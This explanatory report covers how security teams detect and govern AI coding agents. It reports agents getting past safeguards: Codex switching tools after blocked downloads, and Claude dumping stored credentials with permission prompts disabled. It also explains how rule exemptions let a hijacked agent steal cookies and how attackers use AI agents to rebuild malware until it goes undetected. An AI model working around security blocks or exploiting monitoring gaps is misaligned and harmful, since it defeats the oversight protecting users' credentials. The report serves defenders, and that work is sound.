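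Anthropic's checks support using more than one kind of monitor. Its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous autonomous actions, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Another type of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. These results come from replaying incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so they are likely to overstate how well the monitors work. They also don't measure how much legitimate work the monitors would interrupt.

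Under the guidance, senior executives who know the risks should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project after an incident. The guidance also encourages companies to have independent outside auditors assess their controls. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees. Johnson notes that critics think the AI companies depend too much on a few small research organisations like METR and should use established incident-response firms.

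### What the guidance offers outside victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (December 2026) objected that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is too strong if it means that the guidance overlooks victims. The agencies' definition mentions effects on external parties. Practice 2 includes setting up channels for affected third parties to report incidents and send information, and practice 8 is about coordinating with them.

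The objection is stronger when applied to the guidance's intended audience. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for developers, and it is voluntary. The developer also decides how severe an incident was, although the victim may be better able to judge the damage.

A reporting channel also works only if the victim knows whom to contact. PyPI dealt with the malicious package long before Anthropic's review, but a package from a newly registered account does not identify an AI company. Neither does a false tip submitted through a web form. In such cases only the developer can connect the incident to its model, so the victim's protection depends on how quickly the developer searches its own records.

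The developer also has the best evidence, because the transcript can show what else the agent tried and where it sent the data. Anthropic notified the affected parties and published the Mythos 5 transcript. A less forthcoming company could technically comply with "coordinate with affected parties" by sending a short email.

Organisations can prepare for some of this themselves. SANS, a security training organisation, has a readiness checklist that companies can use to check whether their response plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. The request should probably include the relevant parts of the transcript, the times of the agent's actions and confirmation that the developer has deleted any data the agent took.

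NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The guide would be a natural place for advice to victims, because it is meant for any organisation handling a cybersecurity incident, whether or not it is involved in building AI.

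## Ordinary coding agents that set off intrusion alarms

The coding agents a company's own employees use can set off rules written to catch intruders, even while doing harmless routine work. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security company Sophos had seen Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex do this on its customers' machines. Those customers have to decide which alerts to turn off, and a hijacked agent could go unnoticed if they choose carelessly.

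### A week of Windows alerts

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of data from June 2026, collected by the part of the company's Windows software that evaluates programs by their behaviour. It examines the rules that fired on programs an agent started, either directly or through other programs. Some of these rules block the action, while others silently record it.

Among the blocking rules, credential access made up 56.2% and execution 28.8%. Another 4.1% fell into a category Sophos created for cases where its software stopped an agent from running a little-known program. None of the programs Sophos examined in this category appeared malicious. Among the silent rules, evasion made up 38.5%, command and control (communication with an attacker's server) 34.0% and execution 11.1%. Agents set off silent rules when they make network calls, start other programs and write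 commands in ways that intruders also use.

These are shares by unique machine, so a computer on which the same rule fired a hundred times counts once. Sophos gives no totals. The smallest total that would produce the three blocking percentages is 73 machines, but the real number could be many thousands. Sophos also doesn't give false-positive rates or say how many machines ran agents without setting off a rule. The figures therefore show which kinds of rule agents tend to trigger, but not how often they do it or how much work they make for security teams. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the shift is not large yet.

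### Three rules and the assumptions behind them

One rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocking hits for credential access. It fires when a program uses a Windows function to decrypt login data saved by a browser. Browsers do this all the time, but any other program that does it is often malware stealing passwords or cookies. Decryption by a program other than a browser could therefore be treated as strong evidence of theft.

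In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using /browse, a skill from the popular GStack collection that lets an agent control a browser. The skill started a chain of programs ending in PowerShell, which had Windows decrypt the encrypted data for the current user and passed the result back. The agent may have needed the user's cookies to open pages that require a login. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but thinks it was right for the rule to fire. Decryption is weaker evidence of theft now that a popular tool does it for ordinary reasons, but a program other than the browser has still obtained the user's secrets.

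The second example involves two rules about downloads. Codex was trying to install Python and started with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also download files. Intruders often use such tools because the tools are already on the machine and look legitimate.

| Time | What Codex tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47:35 | Downloading the installer with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:47:36 | The same download, saved under a different path | Blocked |
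| 06:57:44 | Several more variations with certutil | Blocked |
| 06:57:47 | The same download with bitsadmin, another built-in tool | Blocked by a second rule |

The rules were based on the assumption that few people download software this way for honest reasons. Defenders also used to treat a switch to a second tool as a sign of a human intruder, because a simple script does not look for another method when a command fails. But Codex was downloading from Python's official website, and coding agents are useful partly because they try alternatives after a failure. Both the choice of tool and the switch are now weaker signs of an intruder. The switch still deserves attention because an agent that works around a security block to install Python might also work around a more important one.

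Sophos wrote the third rule more than five years ago to catch malicious PowerShell commands that were mildly disguised by a particular way of formatting text, which can hide a suspicious word from a simple search. The rule worked when almost no one but attackers wrote commands in this style, but AI agents now use similar formatting in harmless commands. Sophos has already adjusted the rule to reduce false positives. The original evidence has lost more value here than in the other two examples, because unusual formatting does no harm in itself.

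Two of Sophos's other examples are harder to dismiss. In one, Claude closed the user's browsers, ran a Python script that read their stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. It was running with a flag that turns off permission requests. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. In the other, Cursor tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in. The script's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without seeing its contents.

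### Recognising an agent by its process lineage

A rule can treat agents differently from other programs only if it can identify them. The record of a PowerShell command does not show that an AI requested it, but the chain of processes that launched the command may lead back to an agent.

*AI coding agents are running on your machines* (Hernández and Lo Prete, 2026) describes how the cloud security company Sysdig monitors coding agents. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded three agents with Falco, an open-source tool that tracks the requests programs make to the operating system. All three start a new, short-lived shell for each command the model requests. In one session, five rounds of this took 10 seconds and involved 64 program launches, while the developer saw a single response.

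The agents look different to the operating system, however:

| Agent | How it runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | As a program built on the Bun runtime, in a location that depends on the installation |
| Gemini CLI | As a script inside Node.js, which many unrelated programs also use |
| Codex CLI | As a separate program with its own distinctive location |

A rule that treated every Node.js process as an agent would match a great deal of ordinary software. Sysdig therefore had to work out how to identify each agent under its various installation methods. Its rules then look for four things:

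- an agent's installation
- another program opening the agent's configuration folder, which holds its access tokens
- the agent reading sensitive files
- flags that switch off the agent's safety controls

Carter (2026) wrote in *Runtime security for AI coding agents* that these rules would help security teams distinguish legitimate activity from suspicious behaviour. Hernández and Lo Prete more cautiously say that the rules do not try to interpret an agent's intent. Falco cannot detect a prompt injection directly because it happens inside the model, so the rules detect its effects, such as the agent opening a file of passwords. The alert would be the same if the user had asked the agent to open that file. Sysdig tuned the rules on production systems but gives no error rates.

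Elastic uses process lineage to make some alerts more prominent. A rule that Elastic (2026) added on 27 February works roughly like this:

```
FIND  parent programs with a listed name
         (claude, cursor, codex and others),
      or Node.js running OpenClaw
MARK  each of them as an agent
WHEN  Elastic's endpoint software raises an alert
IF    a marked agent is in the program's lineage
AND   the alert is not one of four exempted types
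THEN  raise a critical alert
```

Three of the four exempted types come from rules that are already specific to AI tools, so Elastic probably exempted them to avoid a second alert about the same event. By 25 November Elastic had extended the exemptions to nine types and required at least two different detections under the same agent. An agent that sets off only one rule therefore no longer causes a critical alert, whether it is building software or has been hijacked, although the original, less prominent alert remains.

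Using lineage to draw attention to an alert is safer than using it to dismiss one. Elastic's rule recognises most agents by name, and an attacker can call any program claude.exe. That disguise would only attract more attention under Elastic's rule, but it would hide the attack if a company ignored alerts from programs with that name. Checking the software maker's digital signature would defeat the disguise, but would not help if the attacker had hijacked the real agent.

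### A tunnel from a developer's Mac

In July 2026 Elastic found a case in which lineage identified the agent but did not reveal whether anything was wrong. One search started from the reputation of a web domain and another from a group of related alerts, and both led to the same Mac. The machine had been producing alerts since 20 July, many of them about VPN and tunnelling programs. On 23 July Claude Code was running there with a flag that reduced the number of approval prompts. Programs under it then took several steps that an intruder might also take:

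| What the programs did | Elastic rule that fired |
|---|---|
| Waited for a public web address to respond, logged in with a password and retrieved figures on spending | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
| Opened a tunnel that made a local application available on the internet | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| Installed LaunchAgents to keep the application and its tunnels running | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
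| Checked whether related programs were running | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |

A tunnel of this kind gets around the protection a firewall normally gives a laptop. The tunnelling program connects outwards to a provider, which creates a public web address and sends visitors' requests back through the open connection. People elsewhere can then reach the application without anyone opening a port in the firewall. A LaunchAgent is a macOS settings file that can start a program when the user logs in. One of the LaunchAgents here was a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds.

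The developer may have wanted to use a dashboard remotely and asked Claude Code to set up access. The data included figures on spending and ads, which fits this explanation. But the activity could also have been an intruder's. The repeated requests to the login page resembled malware contacting its controller, and the tunnel providers were free services that attackers also use. The script also contained status messages in Cyrillic, though this is weak evidence because many honest developers write in Cyrillic. Elastic concluded that it could not determine from the telemetry which explanation was correct.

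Elastic recommends treating such a case as high severity even when it looks like a developer's improvised setup. This seems right, because the risk is there whether a developer or an intruder created the setup. The application was reachable from the internet, and the password was visible in the recorded commands. The LaunchAgents could also keep the tunnel open long after the developer had closed Claude Code and forgotten about it. The alert may have been a false positive for an intrusion, but it correctly identified an exposed application.

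The case also shows a limit of process lineage. macOS starts LaunchAgents through its launch program, launchd, so a tunnel that restarts this way no longer has Claude Code as an ancestor. Elastic saw a second tunnelling program, ngrok, first under a shell and later under launchd. A rule that covers only an agent's descendants could detect the creation of the LaunchAgent but miss the tunnel when it restarts the next morning.

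### Why rules about agents go out of date

Elastic publishes its detection rules, so outsiders can see how much maintenance they need. Comparing dated versions from 2026 shows several causes.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) alerts when a listed AI program opens files such as browser password databases. The 8 January version did not list Windsurf, Zed, OpenCode or Goose, but Elastic had added all four by 25 September. Elastic's lineage rule still did not list OpenCode or Goose in late November, so even one company's rules can cover different agents. The lineage rule also looks for a program called gemini-cli, so it would probably miss Gemini CLI when it runs inside Node.js.

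OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* (2026), a rule created on 2 February, looks for all three names in the command that started Node.js. If the developers rename the program again and the old names disappear from that command, the rule will stop working until somebody adds the new name.

**New skills and connectors.** A new skill or connector can change an agent's behavior without an update to the agent itself. Installing GStack's browser skill, for example, gives an agent a reason to decrypt browser data. Connecting an agent to a new online service can trigger Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* rule, which alerts when an AI tool on a Mac contacts an unfamiliar domain. In March 2026, Elastic changed how this rule handles certain domains and reported a 34% reduction in unhelpful alerts.

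In the same set of changes, Elastic cut the noise from its OpenClaw rule by 99% by exempting commands that list nearby devices on the network, so nearly all of the noise had come from one harmless default behaviour of the agent. By 7 April Elastic had extended the exemption to more versions of these commands, including one for Windows, but it still tagged the rule as noisy in September.

Flags can change too. Elastic's June rule, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* (2026), has separate lists of program names and flags for five agents. If a developer renames a flag, somebody has to update the list. If an agent starts approving its own actions by default, there may be no flag to find. The rule's label can also become outdated even while Elastic maintains the condition. The September version still carried the label T1562.001, which MITRE had replaced in April.

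### Four responses to a noisy rule

Intrusions are so rare that a modest number of harmless alerts from agents can outnumber the real alerts. Security teams therefore have good reason to change a noisy rule. Elastic's *Tune detection rules* advises rewriting a rule that catches normal behaviour everywhere, and adding an exception when the behaviour is known to be safe only in a particular environment. Elastic's guide to managing rules recommends trying an exception first and disabling the rule only as a last resort.

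For the rule about decrypting browser data, a team could choose among these responses:

| Response | What the team would do | Benefit | Risk if someone hijacks the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the agent | Ignore decryption by any program that a coding agent started | The harmless alerts stop | The agent can steal browser data without an alert |
| Narrow the rule | Allow one approved skill on a few test machines | Approved work continues | The attacker can misuse that skill on those machines |
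| Lower the severity | Record the decryption without blocking it | Work continues and analysts keep the evidence | The data may be gone before anyone looks |
| Keep blocking | Leave the rule alone | The browser data stay protected | The agent may try another method |

Exempting the agent is the easiest response and usually the most dangerous. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to test a website, and the agent uses a skill that decrypts browser cookies. The next day the agent reads a project file containing a hidden instruction to decrypt the same cookies and send them to an attacker. The process lineage can be identical on both days, running from Claude Code to a shell and then to PowerShell. The exemption would look like this:

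```
WHEN  PowerShell decrypts browser data
AND   no coding agent is in its lineage
THEN  block it
```

The second condition is not met in either case, so the rule raises no alert for the theft or the test. It would also raise no alert if an agent decided by itself to read the cookies, or if an intruder started Claude Code to read them.

Exempting a conventional program from alarms is safer than exempting a coding agent. A backup service's code limits what it normally does, so a team that exempts the service has some idea of what it is allowing. Hernández and Lo Prete point out that a coding agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, and that it can use any file or network connection available to its user. An exemption for the agent therefore covers whatever someone can prompt it to do.

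The damage can extend beyond one computer. A rule listed on detection.fyi, a website that collects detection rules, flags coding agents that delete cloud servers, storage or user accounts. The rule's description cites a malicious release of the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer as an example of how an attacker could use an agent's existing cloud credentials against its user.

Narrowing a rule takes more work but can preserve most of its value. One rule on detection.fyi alerts only when a program started, directly or indirectly, by Visual Studio Code or Cursor opens at least two different sensitive files, such as a browser's password store and a cloud access token. A tool that needs one credential can therefore read it without triggering an alert, but so can an attacker who wants only one.

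Teams can also distinguish an agent's own credentials from other people's. On the July Mac, Claude Code's expected behaviour included reading its own access token from the keychain, the Mac's password store. On another machine, Elastic's software blocked a Cursor session's attempt to dump decrypted keychain contents and pick out tokens for other services. A rule could allow the first action and still block the second.

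But exceptions tend to grow. In January, Elastic's rule on sensitive files let Claude open its own copy of a Windows file called Local State, which can hold a key for decrypting stored cookies, without an alert. By September, the exception let any listed agent open many other applications' copies too. Elastic had reported in March that changing how the rule handled this file reduced the rule's noise by 74%. The rule still covers Chrome's copy, which is in a different folder, and still alerts when an agent opens a cookie file. The exception therefore opened a fairly small gap, but a wider one than was needed to let Claude open its own file.

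Lowering a rule's severity keeps the evidence without interrupting analysts as often. In June 2026 Elastic tried this with rules for curl and wget, two programs that download files. The rules first filter out known harmless destinations, partly using process lineage. A language model then classifies what is left as malicious, harmless or suspicious. Suspicious cases produce low-severity alerts, and harmless ones produce none. Elastic mainly worried that frequent false alarms would lead analysts to close real alerts without looking at them.

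Elastic tested the wget version for seven days. Only three destinations reached the model, which classified two as harmless and one as suspicious. The test showed that the system worked from start to finish, but it included no known attacks, so it did not measure how many the model would miss. The commands could also contain prompt injections aimed at the model. Elastic instructs the model to treat the commands only as data, which may help but is not a reliable defence.

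A low severity rating suits behaviour that matters mainly in combination with other events, such as an agent listing the programs running on a computer. It is a poor choice for credential theft, because an attacker can use the stolen credentials long before an analyst reviews the day's minor alerts.

Continuing to block gives the strongest protection but can make legitimate tools unusable. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that SentinelOne's security software treated Google's coding agent Antigravity as ransomware and quarantined it. The user suspects that the agent triggered the block by running automated commands and creating files rapidly. This is one person's account, but a company in that position would have to change the rule or stop using the agent.

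Blocking can also lead an agent to look for another route, as Codex did. Rules covered both of the download tools it used, but they might not have covered a third. A team that keeps the block should therefore give the agent an approved way to install software, so that it is less likely to look for a workaround.

### Actions that deserve an alert whoever performs them

Sophos and Elastic both conclude that some alerts should stay on even when an agent triggers them. Sophos lists decrypting browser credentials, dumping saved Windows logins, writing to startup folders and trying one built-in download tool after another. Elastic adds tunnels, LaunchAgents and passwords sent in web requests. Most of these actions expose a secret or create access that outlasts the session, whether the cause is an attacker, a hijacked agent or a developer's careless request.

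The old PowerShell rule is different because the formatting it detects matters only as a clue to who wrote the command, so Sophos could reasonably narrow the rule once agents began writing the same way. When a rule becomes noisy, a team could first ask whether it would want to know about the action even if it were certain no attacker was involved. If so, it should keep the alert and change who receives it. For the July Mac, the first message could go to the developer, who would know whether the dashboard was theirs and could close the tunnel. An analyst should still check the answer, because an intruder who controls the machine might be replying.

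In its rule on permission flags, Elastic recommends limiting any unavoidable exception to particular computers or groups of users. A company could exempt isolated test machines, letting agents run there without approval prompts, and keep the alert on developers' laptops. A hijacked agent on a test machine would still not trigger the alert, but it would have fewer passwords to steal and could not send them out if the machine had no internet connection.

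## MITRE's tests of what a technique label says about detection

When a security team narrows a rule or adds an exception, the rule keeps its ATT&CK label, so the team's coverage map doesn't show the change. The map has one cell for each ATT&CK technique, and a cell is coloured if the team has at least one rule with that technique's label, even if the rule now catches almost nothing.

A program can draw this map without running any rules. The software company Timescale, for example, documents a tool that reads the technique labels from a set of rules and exports a heatmap. A separate command tests whether the rules fire correctly.

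Companies use these maps to choose security products. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, found that at least 19 vendors used ATT&CK in their advertising. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

### One label for many methods

A coloured cell can be misleading because a technique is a broad category. Elastic's whoami rule, for example, colours the cell for T1033 but detects only the program whoami.exe. Malware can also get the account name directly from Windows, which the rule would miss.

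Some rules are narrower still. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time* describes a rule for detecting Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use. The rule is written in Sigma, an open format that teams can convert for use in different products. It fires when a program creates a named pipe (a channel that Windows programs use to exchange data) whose name matches a pattern found in Cobalt Strike configurations.

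The rule is labelled T1055, Process Injection, so it colours the whole cell for that technique on a coverage map. But it only looks for certain names associated with one tool, Cobalt Strike, and its users can change those names in the tool's configuration.

### What four rulesets covered

Virkud and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, measured how much of ATT&CK real products covered. They took the rules of three commercial products and Sigma's crowdsourced collection as they stood in October 2022. They then counted how many of the 191 techniques then in the catalogue had at least one rule:

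| Ruleset | Rules with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Share of 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

A product with more rules did not necessarily cover many more techniques. Splunk had nearly twice as many labelled rules as Elastic but covered only eight more techniques. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, running malicious code through trusted Windows programs. In each commercial product, 19 to 25 of the 191 techniques (10% to 13%) had exactly one rule. These techniques made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the coloured cells on each product's map.

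The vendors gave many of the rules a low priority. When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules that the vendor had scored as high risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Carbon Black scores severity instead of risk, and its coverage fell only from 55% to 46%. Each vendor sets its own scores, so the size of these drops doesn't show which product is better. A low-risk rule can be useful in combination with others, but an analyst with a long queue may never open its alerts, and the map still marks the technique as covered.

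Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the commercial products. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, and found likely reasons for 51 of them. The most common reason, which applied to 21 techniques, was that the suggested detection method was ineffective. MITRE itself said so for 14 of those. Other techniques involve systems that the products don't monitor, or happen on outside platforms, such as when an attacker reads a company's social media. A vendor could cover some of these techniques only by writing rules that often fire on harmless activity, so covering more techniques could make a product worse.

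The catalogue and the products have changed since 2022, so these percentages are out of date. But *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a more recent study, which found that 47% of 14,652 detections needed fixing and that one in three relevant techniques had coverage gaps. Those figures can't be compared directly with the 2022 ones, which included techniques that a product had no realistic way to detect.

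### The same command under different labels

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether products label the same threat with the same techniques. They found 37 threats, such as pieces of malware or criminal groups, that were named in the rules of at least two of the commercial products. For 19 of these threats, no two products had a technique label in common. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all the threats, the products' labels matched on 37 of 296 techniques, or 12.5%.

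These totals probably overstate the disagreement, because two vendors can correctly label different parts of a criminal group's behaviour. The rules for the group FIN7 had 14 techniques between them and no overlap, which could mean that each vendor chose to detect different actions.

The stronger evidence comes from rules that detect nearly the same event. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule that detected someone running nslookup, a Windows tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. The only difference was that Splunk's rule included one extra option. Elastic labeled its rule Application Layer Protocol, under the tactic Command and Control, while Splunk labeled its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, under Exfiltration. The same log line might therefore lead an analyst using Elastic to conclude that the intruder was controlling the machine, and an analyst using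 Splunk to conclude that the intruder was stealing data.

Both labels are reasonable, because the command could serve either purpose. But a company that switched from Elastic to Splunk could lose one coloured cell and gain another with no real change in what it detects, and a company that ran both could appear to cover two techniques. The same problem would arise if a second AI company labelled its own banned accounts and compared the totals with Anthropic's.

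MITRE already warns users not to treat ATT&CK as a bingo card. When Virkud and colleagues showed MITRE their results, one staff member argued that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and that the diversity could even be positive. The researchers accept that experienced analysts can cope with several valid explanations of an alert, but they object to using the labels as a score, because a score is only useful if the same detection earns the same credit everywhere.

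### Implementation coverage and detection quality

In September 2026 MITRE released two measures intended to show what detection a coloured cell represents. Implementation coverage is how much of a behaviour a team's rules can detect, and detection quality is how good the signals are that the rules rely on. Both measures are part of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026), a project on making detection rules harder to evade.

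An implementation is a distinct way of carrying out a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) gives the example of creating a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a set time. An intruder can do this through PowerShell, the command-line program schtasks.exe, a direct change to the Registry (the Windows settings database) or an XML file that defines the task. Each method creates a scheduled task but leaves different records. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8.

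MITRE found the denominator by building a catalogue of implementations from the examples in ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attack techniques. It used a large language model to break this material down into steps. The fraction therefore depends on which implementations are already known and how they are separated in the catalogue. Splitting one implementation into two could change a score of 2/8 to 2/9 or 3/9 without any change to the rules.

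Detection quality has two parts, robustness and precision. Robustness is how difficult it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate a signal. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), the version before this release, divides it into five levels. Here they are with illustrative examples for an intruder who creates a scheduled task:

| Level | What the signal depends on | Example |
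|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that is easily changed | The name of the intruder's file |
| 2 | A tool the attacker brought | A command-line option that only the intruder's tool uses |
| 3 | A tool that was already there | The use of schtasks.exe |
| 4 | Something that some implementations require | A record that two of the methods always leave |
| 5 | Something the technique itself requires | Windows registering the new task, whichever method created it |

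The project also takes into account where a record comes from, because an intruder can usually interfere with an application's own log more easily than with events recorded by the operating system's core.

Precision here is how well a signal distinguishes malicious activity from harmless activity. MITRE's "scoring dictionary" lists standard robustness and precision values for different log sources and their fields. A program can look up the fields a rule uses, so an analyst doesn't have to judge each one by hand.

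Standard values make scoring faster and more consistent, but they can't reflect how common attacks are at a particular company, or whether its developers use coding agents that set off its rules. The precision score is therefore not the share of a company's alerts that are correct. To find that share, a team would still have to count its own false positives.

MITRE's Detection Coverage Calculator reads Sigma rules, identifies the records and fields they need, and produces a spreadsheet of each rule's robustness, precision and implementation coverage. Feffer describes field-level mappings for Windows Security events and for Sysmon, Microsoft's more detailed logging tool. The calculator is therefore most useful for conventional intrusions on Windows. A rule about an AI agent's tool calls would need similar mappings for a very different kind of log.

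### A rule that detects two methods out of five

Suppose a technique has five implementations, A to E, and a team has one rule to detect it. The rule detects A by the file name of a tool that intruders often use, and B by a system change that B always causes.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage map | The technique is covered |
| Implementation coverage | 2/5 |
| Robustness | Very low for A, high for B |
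| Precision | High for A, because few honest programs have that file name; moderate for B, because administrators sometimes make the same change |

Now suppose an intruder renames the file. The rule no longer detects this intruder's use of A, but the cell on the map stays coloured. The score also stays at 2/5, because the calculator works from the rule's logic, which hasn't changed. The team could have seen from the low robustness score that this could happen, but not from the map.

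The team could respond by adding ten rules for ten other file names. The technique would then look very well covered on a map that uses darker shades for more rules, but the rules would still detect only A and B.

The fraction can also mislead because it counts all five implementations equally. If intruders use A in 70% of attacks and B in 15%, the original rule catches 85% of attacks, much more than 2/5. Once they all rename the file, it catches only 15%, much less than 2/5. A team needs to know which implementations intruders use as well as how many its rules can detect.

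A rule that detected an event common to all five implementations would score 5/5 for implementation coverage and be hard to evade. But if administrators caused the same event 500 times a day, analysts would probably ignore the rule's alerts. MITRE is therefore right to score precision separately from coverage and robustness.

### The 144 rules and Volt Typhoon

MITRE has published two case studies with the new release. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. It concluded that the ATT&CK labels did not show how deep or good the rules' coverage was.

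This supports the argument of Virkud and colleagues with different evidence. They showed that vendors label similar rules differently, while MITRE examined what rules with a given label can detect. But the 144 rules are a small part of Sigma's collection, which already had 2,195 labelled rules in 2022, and they all depend on one family of logs. Rules that use more detailed records might detect more implementations.

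No rule can detect an event that the log doesn't record. If a log records only one of five implementations, even a perfectly written rule can score no better than 1/5. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) had already published a method for choosing logs in February 2026, which includes the minimum records needed to detect a technique and a score for how much confidence each source deserves. A team with poor coverage may need to collect different data before writing more rules.

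The second case study tested coverage against the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group has broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, US agencies and others. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in the rules' robustness and precision.

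Volt Typhoon is a demanding test because it uses built-in tools instead of custom ones. MITRE's *Dark Reading*, a summary of an article in that security publication, describes how the group stayed undetected for more than 300 days at an electricity and water utility in Littleton. A rule that looks for the file name of a known hacking tool would miss such an intrusion, and one that looks for the built-in tools would also fire on administrators. Precision is therefore likely to be the harder problem, and a team may have to look for several suspicious actions close together instead of any single one.

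Robustness still matters against such a group because an intruder who relies on built-in tools can often switch between them, as Codex did when it moved from certutil to bitsadmin.

### When attackers rebuild their tools automatically

Other groups do bring their own tools, and AI is making those tools easier to change. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a group it links to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to monitor whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product flagged a tool, the agents changed and rebuilt it, and they were designed to continue until it was no longer detected.

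Attackers have long changed their tools after being caught, but the work took time, so each new detection slowed them down. Anthropic warns that attackers with AI could quickly undermine defenders' ability to slow them down "via static detections alone". A static detection typically matches a fixed feature of a file, such as a sequence of bytes in its code.

A simple model shows why the speed of rebuilding matters. Let *D* be the number of days defenders need to detect a new version of a tool, and *R* the number of days attackers need to rebuild it after that. In each cycle, the attackers have a working tool for *D* days and none for *R* days. The share of the time they are without one is:

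*R* / (*D* + *R*)

If *D* is 5 days and *R* is 20 (both invented figures), the attackers are without a working tool 80% of the time. If AI reduces *R* to 1 day, that share falls to about 17%. If defenders then halve *D* to 2.5 days, it rises only to about 29%. To get back to 80%, they would have to detect each new version within six hours.

Even a detection released that quickly would not help some victims. Part of GTG-20006's Windows malware was designed to stop security updates on the infected machine, so new signatures would not reach it. A behavioural rule already running there would not depend on an update, though malware might also try to switch it off.

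Rules at level 1 on MITRE's scale, which match file hashes, file names and other values that attackers choose, are likely to lose value fastest. Changing a file's contents changes its hash, so a rule that matches the old hash misses the new version. Rules at level 2, which match features of an attacker's own tool, may be next. They used to be considerably harder to evade than level 1 rules because rewriting a tool takes more skill and time than renaming it, but an AI agent that can rewrite the tool reduces that difference.

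Detection rules tied to what the attacker has to do should last longer. GTG-20006 had a tool for stealing passwords saved in browsers, and any version of that tool has to access them. The group also exported victims' mailboxes in bulk and registered its own devices with victims' organisations. Rebuilding Windows malware doesn't hide those actions from the email service or the system that manages accounts.

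But harmless software, including coding agents that decrypt browser data, also produces many of these longer-lasting signals. AI can therefore weaken both kinds of rule, by helping attackers avoid the fragile ones and by adding false positives to the robust ones. Defenders will probably have to do more to check the context of an action, such as whether an administrator had planned the mailbox export and where the data went.

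The GTG-20006 case doesn't show how well behavioural rules held up. Anthropic doesn't say whether the security products flagged the malware for what its files contained or for what it did when it ran, and many products check both. If behavioural rules flagged some of the malware, the agents may have evaded those rules too. Anthropic also doesn't report how many rebuilds succeeded or how long they took, and says only that capable attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory".

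Defenders could learn more by keeping successive versions of the same malware and running each, in isolation, against rules from all five of MITRE's levels. If level 1 rules stopped firing after one rebuild and level 5 rules still fired after twenty, the case for moving effort to behavioural rules would be much stronger. The test would also have to include ordinary activity by administrators and agents, because otherwise a rule that fires on everything would pass.

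## Permission rules for agents, written by people or by models

Intrusion rules examine what programs do on a computer, usually without knowing what the user asked for. Permission rules act earlier, checking each tool call before it runs and allowing or blocking it based on the tool's name and arguments. They can stop a harmful email before it is sent, but somebody has to decide in advance which emails are harmless. People can write these rules by hand, or language models can write them from the user's request, records of past work or examples of failures.

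### A rule about email

Suppose a company lets its agent send email only to colleagues. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
ALLOW  send_email
WHEN   the recipient's address ends in "@example.com"
ELSE   block the call and tell the agent why
```

| Call the agent proposes | Decision | Is the decision right? |
|---|---|---|
| Send meeting notes to a colleague, as the user asked | Allow | Yes |
| Send the customer list to an unknown outside address, as a planted instruction asked | Block | Yes |
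| Send the month's invoices to the company's outside accountant, as the user asked | Block | No |

The rule treats the accountant and the thief alike because it checks only the address. An administrator could add the accountant's exact address as an exception, but would have to remember to remove it if the company changed accountants. The rule can also allow too much, since it would let a hijacked agent send the salary list to every employee.

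A rule of this kind gives the same answer every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based system for vetting agents' tools, warns that a consistent answer is not necessarily correct. A wrong rule or a missing exception produces the same wrong decision every time. According to *NOMOS* (2026), the policy engineer also replaces the model as the bottleneck when a person has to write and maintain every check.

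### How Progent enforces a policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced a language for writing such rules. Each rule names a tool, says whether to allow or forbid it, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. It also has a priority and a fallback, which is what happens when Progent blocks the call. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message telling the agent to try another way. When an agent proposes a call, Progent does the following:

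1. It takes the rules that apply to that tool.
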